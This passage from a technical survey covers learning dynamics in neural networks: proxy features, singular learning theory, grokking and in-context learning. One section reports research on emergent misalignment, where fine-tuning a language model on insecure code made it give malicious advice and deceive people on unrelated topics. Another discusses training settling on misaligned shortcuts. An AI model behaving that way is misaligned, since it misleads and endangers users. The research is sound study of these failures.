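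Park and colleagues varied the "concept signal", meaning how much the picture changes when a concept changes, by adjusting the contrast between red and blue or the difference between large and small. The stronger a concept's signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to get that concept right in 80% of the small blue pictures. The linear theory would suggest this, because the concepts are the inputs and the pixels are the outputs, so a larger change in the picture means a stronger mode. But they did not compare learning times with the formula, so the agreement is qualitative.

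Before a model could combine the two concepts, it produced images similar to the training pictures that matched the concept with the stronger signal. If that concept was size, a request for a small blue object produced something close to a small red one.

The models became able to make the right picture before ordinary requests could elicit it. From about 6,000 training steps, Park and colleagues could consistently get small blue objects by adding a "blue" component to the model's internal activations, or by exaggerating the colour in the request. Ordinary requests worked only after about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never worked in others. One model trained on photographs of faces did not learn to produce women with hats on request in two million steps, but it could produce them when the researchers intervened on its activations, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. Neither the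 loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the models became able to vary size and colour independently.

Park and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the problem of the coin and the wall. They trained models on circles and triangles but hid the word "red" in some descriptions of red triangles. As they hid it more often, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. When the word was hidden half the time, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps, but all five succeeded after about 1,000 steps if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request. For at least some of this training, the models had learned the intended distinction but did not use it in response to normal requests. A theory of the order in which a network learns concepts would not by itself predict which of those concepts control its behaviour.

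### Word vectors

The closest quantitative match with realistic data comes from word2vec, which appeared earlier as a test of infinite-width limits. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are short. In the simplest version, training then makes the inner product of the vectors for words i and j approach

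(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. This target is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never do.

The model learns the eigenvectors of the table of these targets one after another, largest eigenvalues first, each along the same S-shaped curve. Unlike Saxe and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues do not need aligned initial weights or special assumptions about the data. They trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia text and found that its learning curves, features and scores on standard tests were close to those of word2vec. Each of the first few directions it learned corresponded to a recognisable topic.

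The solution requires the loss to give every pair of words the same total weight. Karkada and colleagues can also find the final vectors for one more general kind of weighting, but for arbitrary weights they don't know which approximation the model learns or how it learns it. Word2vec also captures very little of what a language model does, since it ignores word order and has only linear layers.

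### Where the order fails

The linear theory does not explain how networks learn some tasks, such as parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are on. For two bits written as +1 or −1, the correct answer is their product. Each bit on its own is uncorrelated with the answer, so M is zero and a linear network learns nothing. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which nonlinear networks learned such tasks abruptly after a long delay, during which they made gradual progress that the loss curve did not show. The delay looks like a plateau between saddles, but the singular values of M could not have predicted it.

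In other cases, the training method changes the order:

- *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of the settings it tested. The exception was a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained with Adam. There the relation reversed.
- *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studied a simplified model of predicting the next word. With an ordinary squared error it learned the modes in turn. Once the loss weighted the errors differently, it learned all of them at the same time.

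The order of learning also depends on the task. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that a language model learned parts of speech, such as noun and verb, earlier than topics. The word-vector model of Karkada and colleagues learned topics first. The results are compatible because grammar helps a lot in predicting the next word, while subject matter helps more when a model only counts neighbouring words. Applying the order found in one kind of model to another therefore requires working out what each is learning to predict.

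### A salient proxy

In the semantic example, the order of learning matters only if training stops early, since the network eventually learns every mode. When two signals explain the training data equally well, the order matters even if training runs to completion, because once the network fits the data, no training error remains to shift it from one signal to the other.

Suppose developers want a network's output to follow a signal z₁, and z₂ is a proxy for that signal. Each equals +1 or −1. The network receives z₁ and 3·z₂ as inputs, so the proxy is three times as prominent, much as a long wall is more prominent than a small coin. Throughout training, z₁ = z₂ and the correct output is z₁.

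The inputs are perfectly correlated, so the whitening assumption fails, but the calculation is still easy. Every training input is a multiple of (1, 3), and gradient descent therefore changes the first layer only in that direction. If the weights start out vanishingly small, the trained network computes c·(1·z₁ + 3·3z₂) for some constant c. Fitting the data requires c = 0.1, which gives

f = 0.1·z₁ + 0.9·z₂.

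The factor of 3 enters twice, once through the input and once through the weight. If the two signals later have opposite signs, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, the output is −0.8, which matches the sign of the proxy.

The two signals belong to a single mode, so the network learns both at once, and the order of learning does not affect this result. Depth does not affect it either, because a single layer trained from zero ends up with the same weights. The result does depend on the architecture. Here every hidden neuron receives both signals, whereas in the earlier example of a rich agent each feature had its own neuron, and the larger feature accounted for almost all of the output.

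As with the kernel agent, more varied data would eventually correct the network. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent in 2% of the examples, and time is measured with C and M as averages over the data instead of totals. The network still comes close to the weights 0.1 and 0.9 within about 2τ. The two signals contribute equally only at roughly 35τ, after which z₁ contributes more.

Nonlinear networks can be more extreme and rely on one feature alone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either half reveals the class. The networks used only the digit. They still separated the classes perfectly when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the examples, but their performance fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits. Larger models and ensembles did not help. *From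 the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use the photograph, by treating the top ranks in a network's spectrum as its most important features. In these experiments, a feature is salient if a simple rule can use it to separate the classes, which is not the same as having a large input.

Like the kernel example, the toy case lets us predict which of two equally successful rules a network will follow, but only if we already know the two signals and their sizes. The prediction is also fragile, since dividing the second input by 3, a routine step in preparing data, changes the result to 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂.

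The solution covers single outputs, not how an agent's actions combine over many steps, so a network can follow z₂ without having z₂ as a goal. *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* (Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe, 2025) gives a related reason for caution. People and animals learning a task often seem to try one strategy after another, as if testing hypotheses. Networks trained by gradient descent can go through similar stages without any explicit notion of a strategy. In these networks, each apparent strategy is a saddle point, and learning slows down near it.

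## Free energy and phase transitions in training

Gardner counted the weight settings that store a set of patterns. Her approach suggests studying which solution a network learns by measuring how much of weight space each solution occupies, instead of following gradient descent step by step. A network may learn a solution that very many weight settings produce over one that fits the data slightly better. Physicists combine the number of weight settings and the fit to the data into one quantity, the free energy. The solution with the lowest free energy can change abruptly as the amount of data or noise changes. Some alignment researchers use this picture to explain how training could settle on a simple but unintended solution.

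### A probability over weights

The Gibbs distribution gives the probability of finding a physical system in each of its states at temperature T. For a network with weights w it reads

p(w) = φ(w) exp(−L(w)/T) / Z,

where φ(w) is the probability of the weights before training, L(w) is the loss, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At high temperatures, the loss hardly matters. At low temperatures, only weights with nearly the lowest loss are probable.

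If a region of weight space has a constant loss L and contains a fraction V of the initial probability, its free energy at temperature T is F = L − T ln V, and its probability is proportional to exp(−F/T). If region A has a loss of 0.10, and region B has a loss of 0.12 but a million times A's initial probability, the two are equally probable at T = 0.02/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0014. B is more probable above this temperature and A below it.

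More data acts like a lower temperature. If the loss is −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over n examples, then the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/n is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of the weights given the data.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

An order parameter Φ, such as the average spin of a magnet, summarises the state of a large system in one number. With d parts, its probability is roughly proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)) for some function S that does not depend on d. When d is large, nearly all the probability lies at the lowest point of S. That point can move in two ways as a setting a changes:

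- If S = aΦ² + Φ⁴, the lowest point is at zero while a is positive. When a turns negative, it moves away gradually and has only reached ±0.1 at a = −0.02. This is a continuous transition, like the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet.
- If S = aΦ² − 2Φ⁴ + Φ⁶, there are low points at 0 and near ±1, which are equally deep at a = 1. As a falls past 1, the most probable value jumps from 0 to about ±1. This is a first-order transition, like the boiling of water.

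In the first-order case, a barrier lies between the old state and the new one. At a = 1 with d = 100, the system is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ times as likely to be at the top of the barrier as at either low point. It can therefore stay in the old state long after the new one has become more probable, as very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. By the Arrhenius law of chemistry, the crossing rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a rate law of this kind and other predictions of the theory on small networks. Some results matched known scaling laws, and others clearly deviated.

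### Does gradient descent sample from this distribution?

The weights end up distributed according to p(w) if every small step of gradient descent also adds random noise of a fixed strength to them and training continues long enough. Physicists call this version of training Langevin dynamics. The strength of the noise sets the temperature, and weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, supplies φ(w).

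Ordinary training differs from this in several ways. Its noise comes from choosing random batches of examples. This noise is stronger in some directions than in others and nearly vanishes once the network fits every example, so no single temperature describes it. Developers also stop training long before the weights could explore all of the available space. A Gibbs distribution does not depend on where training started, but the starting point affected how strongly the lazy and rich agents discussed earlier relied on the end of the level.

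Still, there is some evidence that training resembles the posterior, beyond the earlier finding that gradient descent favours functions common among random networks. *You Are What You Eat* cites work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that generalises, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training tasks. The posterior would shift in the same order as n grows. The working hypothesis in *You Are What You Eat* is that training at step t favours the solutions the posterior would favour for some n that increases with t, which is plausible for this case but unproven in general.

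### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives the free energy of a solution under weaker assumptions than any of the theories described so far. It assumes Bayesian sampling and many independent examples, but does not require infinite width, a particular architecture or normally distributed data.

The theory depends on how quickly the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient (earlier sections use λ for an eigenvalue). If the loss rises quadratically in some direction, the weights can move about √ε in that direction, which contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. Classical statistics assumes that the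 data determine all d parameters, which gives λ = d/2.

Networks violate this assumption because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, a neuron with 100 input weights and one output weight adds just ½ to λ if its output weight is zero, because the input weights then have no effect. If the network uses the neuron, it can add up to 50.5. The learning coefficient λ therefore measures how much of the network a solution uses. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that λ has another advantage, since a smooth change of coordinates can change the curvature of the loss but not λ.

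With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the free energy of the region, divided by the temperature, is approximately

nL + λ ln n.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 5 higher. The posterior gives the complex solution more weight only if 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, which happens above about n = 4,170 examples. The change is fairly sudden. The odds are about 10 to 1 for the simple solution at 3,900 examples and about 11 to 1 for the complex one at 4,440.

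We can apply these numbers to a version of CoinRun in which an agent learns by imitating correct play. Suppose running to the wall adds 0.5 to its loss on the 2% of levels where the coin is elsewhere and nothing on the others, so its average loss is 0.01 higher. If pursuing the coin raises λ by 5, the agent needs about 4,170 levels, 83 of them varied, before pursuing the coin has the lower free energy. If only 1% of levels are varied, it needs about 9,120, of which 91 are varied. The number of varied levels therefore matters much more than their share.

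If no levels are varied, the two rules have equal loss, and *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which rule has the higher posterior probability. The odds are n⁵ to 1 in favour of the simpler rule, so more data of the same kind increases them.

This directly answers which solution training prefers when several fit, but only if λ is known for each. Calculating λ is hard even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on λ for three-layer networks because an earlier formula gave values far from the known ones in some cases.

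### How data could favour the wrong solution

*You Are What You Eat* applies the crossing to alignment. Developers write a specification, express it through training examples, and hope that the network learns what they meant. Even if they do this perfectly, so that the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, a simpler solution that follows the specification on most inputs can have lower free energy when data is limited. The paper predicts that such shortcuts will be common because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. It adds that compressing a finished model to run on a phone also trades accuracy for simplicity.

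Some unwanted patterns might also be easy to learn because they appear in so much of the data. Acquiring resources, for instance, helps with almost any goal. The paper therefore calls for research to give interpretability a mathematical basis, and for research on "patterning", which means working out which data produces a desired internal structure.

The theory shows that a shortcut can be preferred, but not that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. The argument is also weaker when applied to pretraining, because the dataset is so large. With 10 trillion tokens, counted as independent examples, a solution whose λ is higher by a million needs a loss only 0.000003 lower to be preferred, so simplicity matters only between solutions with almost equal loss. It could matter much more in fine-tuning, which may use a few thousand examples, and in situations the training data doesn't cover.

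The paper argues against relying on trial and error alone, because engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed steam engines to extreme pressures. It also disputes the claim that networks are too complicated to understand, since fairly simple tools have already found interpretable structure in large models. It concedes that the understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty because its examples are not independent.

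### Measuring λ in transformers

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers use the method of Lau and colleagues instead, which draws random weights near the trained weights w* and records how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the draws − loss at w*),

where the draws come from a Gibbs distribution with T = 1/(nβ) and an extra term that holds them close to w*. The estimate works for the same reason that each direction of motion of a gas molecule has an average energy of ½kT. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½T to the average, which multiplying by nβ turns into ½.

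In small transformers, the estimate changes at recognisable stages of learning. A version computed for single components separates attention heads with different roles. In 2026 researchers applied it and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a serious weakness in these larger measurements. With the standard settings, the draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, so they no longer describe the neighbourhood of w*. When the draws stay close enough to w* to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the term that holds them there.

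Ji and colleagues therefore confined the draws to a region where the predictions stay the same. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, on the task of choosing the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. They first switched components off to identify the circuit that does this. Then, for each of the model's 144 components, they compared how much the predictions depend on it with how steeply the loss rises when its weights change.

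Ji and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.51 between changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next, after controls. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. The steepness is also an ordinary measure of curvature that statisticians used long before singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of components that were already part of the circuit. The geometry of the loss may help show when a mechanism is forming, but it does not identify the mechanism. It is still unclear what information λ adds beyond curvature in large models.

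### Two accounts of grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could fit their training examples quickly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. They named this grokking. It looks like a phase transition, and it worries safety researchers because they can't predict it from the training loss.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analysed networks trained with added noise until their weights reached equilibrium. In one model, the target function depends on a single direction in the input and has a linear term and a smaller cubic term. The order parameter is the overlap Φ between a hidden neuron's weights and that direction.

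With little data or much noise, every neuron fluctuates around Φ = 0. At a critical point, new low points appear near Φ = ±1, and the remaining error draws some neurons there. Their move reduces that error, so the other neurons stay near Φ = 0. The two groups coexist like vapour and droplets. All the neurons align with the teacher only when there is more data or less noise.

The theory predicts the distribution of Φ and the point at which the network starts to learn the cubic part. Both predictions agreed well with results from an ensemble of 200 trained networks, and the agreement was better for larger networks. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. Rubin and colleagues suggest that neurons with unusual weights could be a warning sign that a model is close to grokking.

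The theory describes equilibrium, so it does not include training time. The approximation used in the calculation also removes the gap between training and test error. The theory therefore explains why features change abruptly, but not why they change so long after the network has fitted its training examples.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, address the delay. In their account, the network first fits the data with its initial features, as kernel regression would, and only later learns better ones. This requires three conditions:

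- The initial kernel must suit the task badly.
- Training must start in the lazy regime.
- There must be enough data for a network that learns features but not for the kernel. For their quadratic target with D inputs, this means somewhere between the order of D and the order of D² examples.

The main evidence is that changing the output multiplier α switched grokking on and off. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it removed the delay. This held for a small model, for MNIST digits and for a one-layer transformer doing modular addition. Grokking also occurred without weight decay and while the weights were growing, which contradicts earlier explanations based on shrinking weights. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a result of poor initialization that developers can remove by rescaling the weights or the targets.

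Weight decay can still drive the later phase in other cases. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training converges quickly to the lazy solution, and weight decay then moves it slowly towards a rich one.

The two main accounts are compatible, since one describes where noisy training ends up and the other describes how ordinary training gets there. The lazy-to-rich account is the better supported explanation of the delay, because adjusting a single setting gradually removes the delay across quite different networks. But Kumar and colleagues give no precise formula for how long the delay lasts or how much data it takes, so even with this account nobody can calculate in advance when the change will happen.

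### Emergent misalignment as a transition

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give malicious advice and deceive people on unrelated topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching, did not change in this way. Emergent misalignment is a natural case for a theory of phase transitions to explain, because a small amount of narrow data seems to change a model's whole character.

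Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked the change through training. Their measure, which acts as an order parameter, is the difference in alignment scores between models trained on secure and insecure code. A second language model scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then grew sharply. Across the affected runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93% of the task performance. But only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs.

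A sharp rise on a graph is weak evidence for a phase transition. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, usually found that misalignment grew smoothly and logarithmically as the training loss fell. A single score may also be a poor order parameter. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Different kinds of misbehaviour also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model invented facts before it gave malicious answers during medical fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment accounted for about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after style and persona.

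A free-energy account would compare a narrow solution, which misbehaves only in code, with a broad one, which misbehaves everywhere. Follow the Gradient cites a finding that the broad solution is more stable and has the lower loss, which would give it the lower free energy unless its λ were much higher. Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset, but found no run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. This is consistent with the broad solution having the lower free energy, but their runs may have failed to reach the narrow one.

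The number of directions open to fine-tuning also matters. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a low-rank matrix added to each weight matrix instead of training all the original weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment fell steadily, almost to zero, as the rank rose from 1 to 64 in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. We would expect this if the broad solution were simpler than the narrow one. However, the pattern did not hold in a model with 14 billion weights, so it does not apply to low-rank training in general.

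First-order transitions usually show hysteresis, meaning the system switches back at a different point from where it first switched. Retraining a misaligned model on good data is close to a test of this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers retrained a misaligned model on secure code. The model was realigned on their main measure within 35 steps, but took much longer on some others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment at first seemed almost immediate, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Any claim of hysteresis would first have to rule out such artefacts.

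None of these experiments used a theory to predict the onset before fine-tuning began. Zhang and colleagues came closest, using a model's activations before fine-tuning to account for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. They fitted this relation to scores from models they had already fine-tuned, so it shows which prompts are vulnerable but not when a new run will become misaligned. An equilibrium theory would also need to explain why runs differ. With the same data and settings, Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, but nL + λ ln n gives the same crossing point for both.

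## Solvable models of attention and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model that reads a few English words with their Italian translations can often translate the next English word. This ability depends on attention, the operation that moves information between the tokens of a text. Theorists have solved several simplified models of attention, and some include a variable for the task that the network infers from its prompt. This variable resembles a goal more closely than anything in the theories discussed so far.

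### Three tokens

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

outᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys. This way of turning scores into positive weights that add up to one is the softmax. Take the text "the cat slept", and suppose that the query of "slept" scores 0 with "the", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Two thirds of what "slept" receives comes from "cat". Most layers run several such operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices.

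At "slept", an attention head could pick out "cat" because it is the previous word or because it is a noun. Both rules pick "cat" in "the cat slept", but in "the cat often slept" the previous-word rule picks "often".

### Position or meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model*, calculated which of these rules fits best. They used a teacher and a student, as in the models that grew out of Gardner's work. Each input is a "sentence" of two random Gaussian vectors with d entries. The teacher mixes the two tokens with the weights

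(1 − ω) × (attention based on content) + ω × A,

where A is a fixed table that gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The student is a single attention layer with one trainable weight vector, which serves for both queries and keys. It receives each token plus a position vector, p for the first token and −p for the second.

As d and the number of training sentences n go to infinity at a fixed ratio n/d, two order parameters describe the student. One, θ, is the overlap between its weights and the teacher's, and the other, m, is the overlap between its weights and p. The calculation finds two important minima of the loss:

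- In the positional solution, θ = 0 and m is positive. Ignoring content, each token then gives itself a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−2m²)), which is 0.6 when m is about 0.45.
- In the semantic solution, m = 0 and θ is positive, so attention depends on what the tokens contain.

The positional solution has the lower training loss when n/d is below a critical value, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. The switch is abrupt, as in a first-order phase transition, with the amount of data in place of temperature. A larger ω raises the critical value because the teacher's answers then depend less on content.

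Experiments with d = 1,000 agreed well with the predicted overlaps and errors. But Cui and colleagues started gradient descent either at the position vector or at the teacher's weights, which nobody would know in practice. From random starting weights, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in a different one. The theory therefore identifies the best solution but does not predict which solution training will find. A 2026 paper, *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, studies how training proceeds in a similar limit.

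In CoinRun, running to the end of the level is roughly a positional rule, while pursuing the coin is a content rule. More data can favour the content rule in the solvable model only because the teacher's answers distinguish the two rules, which the rewards in CoinRun's original training levels did not do.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that a network can solve only by reading its prompt. The prompt contains ℓ examples, each an input vector x with d entries and an answer y = w · x plus noise, followed by a new x. The task vector w stays the same within a prompt but can change between prompts.

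Their model uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials and the normalization. Only the last row of its value matrix affects the answer. Apart from scaling factors and one small extra term, the prediction for the new input is

ŷ = x · Γ((1/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ),

where Γ is a d × d table that combines the key, query and value weights. The average of yᵢxᵢ is roughly Cw, where C is the covariance of the inputs. If training makes Γ close to the inverse of C, the two cancel and the prediction is close to w · x.

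Pretraining uses n prompts built from k distinct tasks. Lu and colleagues let d go to infinity with ℓ/d, k/d and n/d² fixed. These proportions make sense because a prompt needs about d examples to determine the d entries of w, it takes about d tasks to cover every direction, and Γ has d² entries. For d = 100, this means hundreds of examples per prompt, about a hundred tasks and about ten thousand prompts.

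The order parameter is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. With long prompts, ample data and no noise, the gap is 1 − k/d when k is below d and zero when k is above d. Noise widens the gap when k is below d.

An example with d = 3 shows where the gap comes from. If the training tasks are "repeat the first number" and "repeat the second number", the smallest Γ that solves both tasks keeps the first two entries of the estimated w and sets the third to zero. The network can then solve "twice the first plus three times the second", which it has never seen, but it answers zero if the task is "repeat the third number". When k random training tasks cover k of the d directions, on average a fraction 1 − k/d of a new task's squared length lies outside them.

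This example shows that the network does more than recall a list when k is below d, although Lu and colleagues call this regime memorization. They compare the network with a true memorizer, which averages all the known tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The memorizer does well on new tasks only if k grows exponentially with d.

Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and feedforward layers, for d = 20, 40 and 80. The gap depended on k/d in nearly the same way for all three values of d and closed slightly before k = d. The theory predicts that the error peaks when n is about d², the number of entries in Γ. Across four architectures, the value of n at the peak grew as a power of d, with exponents between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. They doubt that this peak would appear in language models, which rarely train on the same text twice.

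Lu and colleagues' calculation describes fully trained networks. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes a similar transition to how fast a network learns each strategy. The examples in a real text also depend on one another, whereas Lu and colleagues assume they are independent. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) accounts for this dependence with an effective context length.

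### Learning in steps

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how linear attention learns the same kind of regression during training, with a new task in every prompt. When the key and query matrices are merged into one, a common simplification in theoretical work, the loss stays flat for a while and then drops once. If the matrices remain separate, as in real transformers, the loss falls in a series of steps, as it does in a deep linear network.

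In the simplest version, a head's contribution is the product of a value, a key and a query, and all three start small. For an input direction with variance λ, the value weight v at first obeys

τ dv/dt = λ²v²,

where τ sets the pace of training. Starting from v₀, it takes a time of about τ/(λ²v₀) to become large. The heads therefore learn one direction at a time, beginning with the one in which the inputs vary most.

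In one experiment, the inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in four directions, and each prompt had 31 examples. The theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and the simulations closely matched these levels. Learning should take about 16 times as long to start in the last direction as in the first.

A network that stops training on the third plateau uses only the two most variable directions. If the answers in a prompt depend entirely on the fourth direction, the network will not use that direction, however many examples the prompt contains. The order of learning determines which instructions a partly trained network can follow.

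Softmax attention showed the same contrast between one drop in the loss and several. But the choice of optimizer can remove the separate drops. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same linear model under an idealised version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions, and finds that all the heads learn at the same time.

### Why the ability can appear suddenly

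In language models, in-context learning often arrives abruptly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced this to attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta", an induction head helps the model to predict "Kowalski". This takes two layers:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it and stores a copy of its content.
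2. In the second, the later "Marta" finds the token that has stored "Marta", which is "Kowalski", and copies it.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while in-context learning improved sharply and the loss showed a small bump. The 2022 researchers also changed the architecture to alter when the heads form. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence of a causal link than the shared timing.

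Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, explained the suddenness with a small network. Each prompt contains eight items with their labels, drawn from 32 possible labels, and then a ninth item to classify. Reddy's simplest model has three parameters. One, b, sets how strongly a label attends to the item before it. Another, a, sets how strongly the ninth item attends to a label whose stored item matches it. The third, c, measures how well the final classifier recognises labels. The attention on the correct label is

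e^y / (e^y + 16), with y = a · e^b / (e^b + 8).

This rises from 15% at y = 1 to 56% at y = 3 and 90% at y = 5. While a is zero, changing b has no effect, and while c is zero, better attention doesn't reduce the loss. Progress on one parameter therefore steepens the loss gradient for the others, and the exponentials steepen it further, so the loss drops sharply.

Before the cliff, the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raises its accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. Learning to guess this way is how c begins to grow. When Reddy removed this stage by putting every possible label in every prompt, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled in a worse solution.

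Later work supports such small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a simplified transformer to 19 parameters. The three that form the induction head grew largest, and when only these three could change, the head emerged in much the same way but slightly faster. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian theory of how heads that copy tokens emerge.

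### An ability that fades

A network can also solve tasks like Reddy's by memorizing which label belongs to each class. Reddy tested which method a network uses by giving familiar items new labels in the prompt. The network outputs the new labels if it relies on the prompt and the old ones if it relies on its weights.

With much longer training, the second method can replace the first. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), the ability to use the context rose and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, even though the context always contained enough information to answer correctly. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a similar decline in BERT-style language models, where accuracy on one form of in-context inference about parts of speech soon fell to chance.

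Networks do not always shift from in-context learning to memorization during training. Reddy's small networks kept learning in context, and Reddy suggests that larger ones may lose this ability by slowly memorizing a finite dataset. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks shifted from relying on context to relying on memory on a character-recognition task, but from memory to context on another task.

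Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, model a network as a gate between two predictors, one that uses the prompt and one that uses answers memorized in the weights. If the gate favours the more accurate predictor, it will switch to memory once the memorized answers become good enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the two strategies help each other as well as compete. When the researchers made the examples in the prompt match the item to classify, the model no longer came to favour memory in the long run, and its in-context ability persisted.

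The training loss doesn't show the switch, which complicates safety testing. A model that follows its prompt at one checkpoint may later ignore it on familiar inputs, so developers would have to repeat the test with changed labels throughout training.

### Tokens as particles

Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), hold the weights fixed and follow the tokens from layer to layer. Normalization keeps each token's vector at a constant length, so the tokens behave like particles moving on a sphere, with depth as time. In the simplest version, the query, key and value of token i all equal its vector xᵢ. The token then moves towards a weighted average of the others, in which token j has weight pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) and β acts as an inverse temperature.

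For two tokens separated by an angle φ, the equation is

dφ/dt = −2p sin φ,

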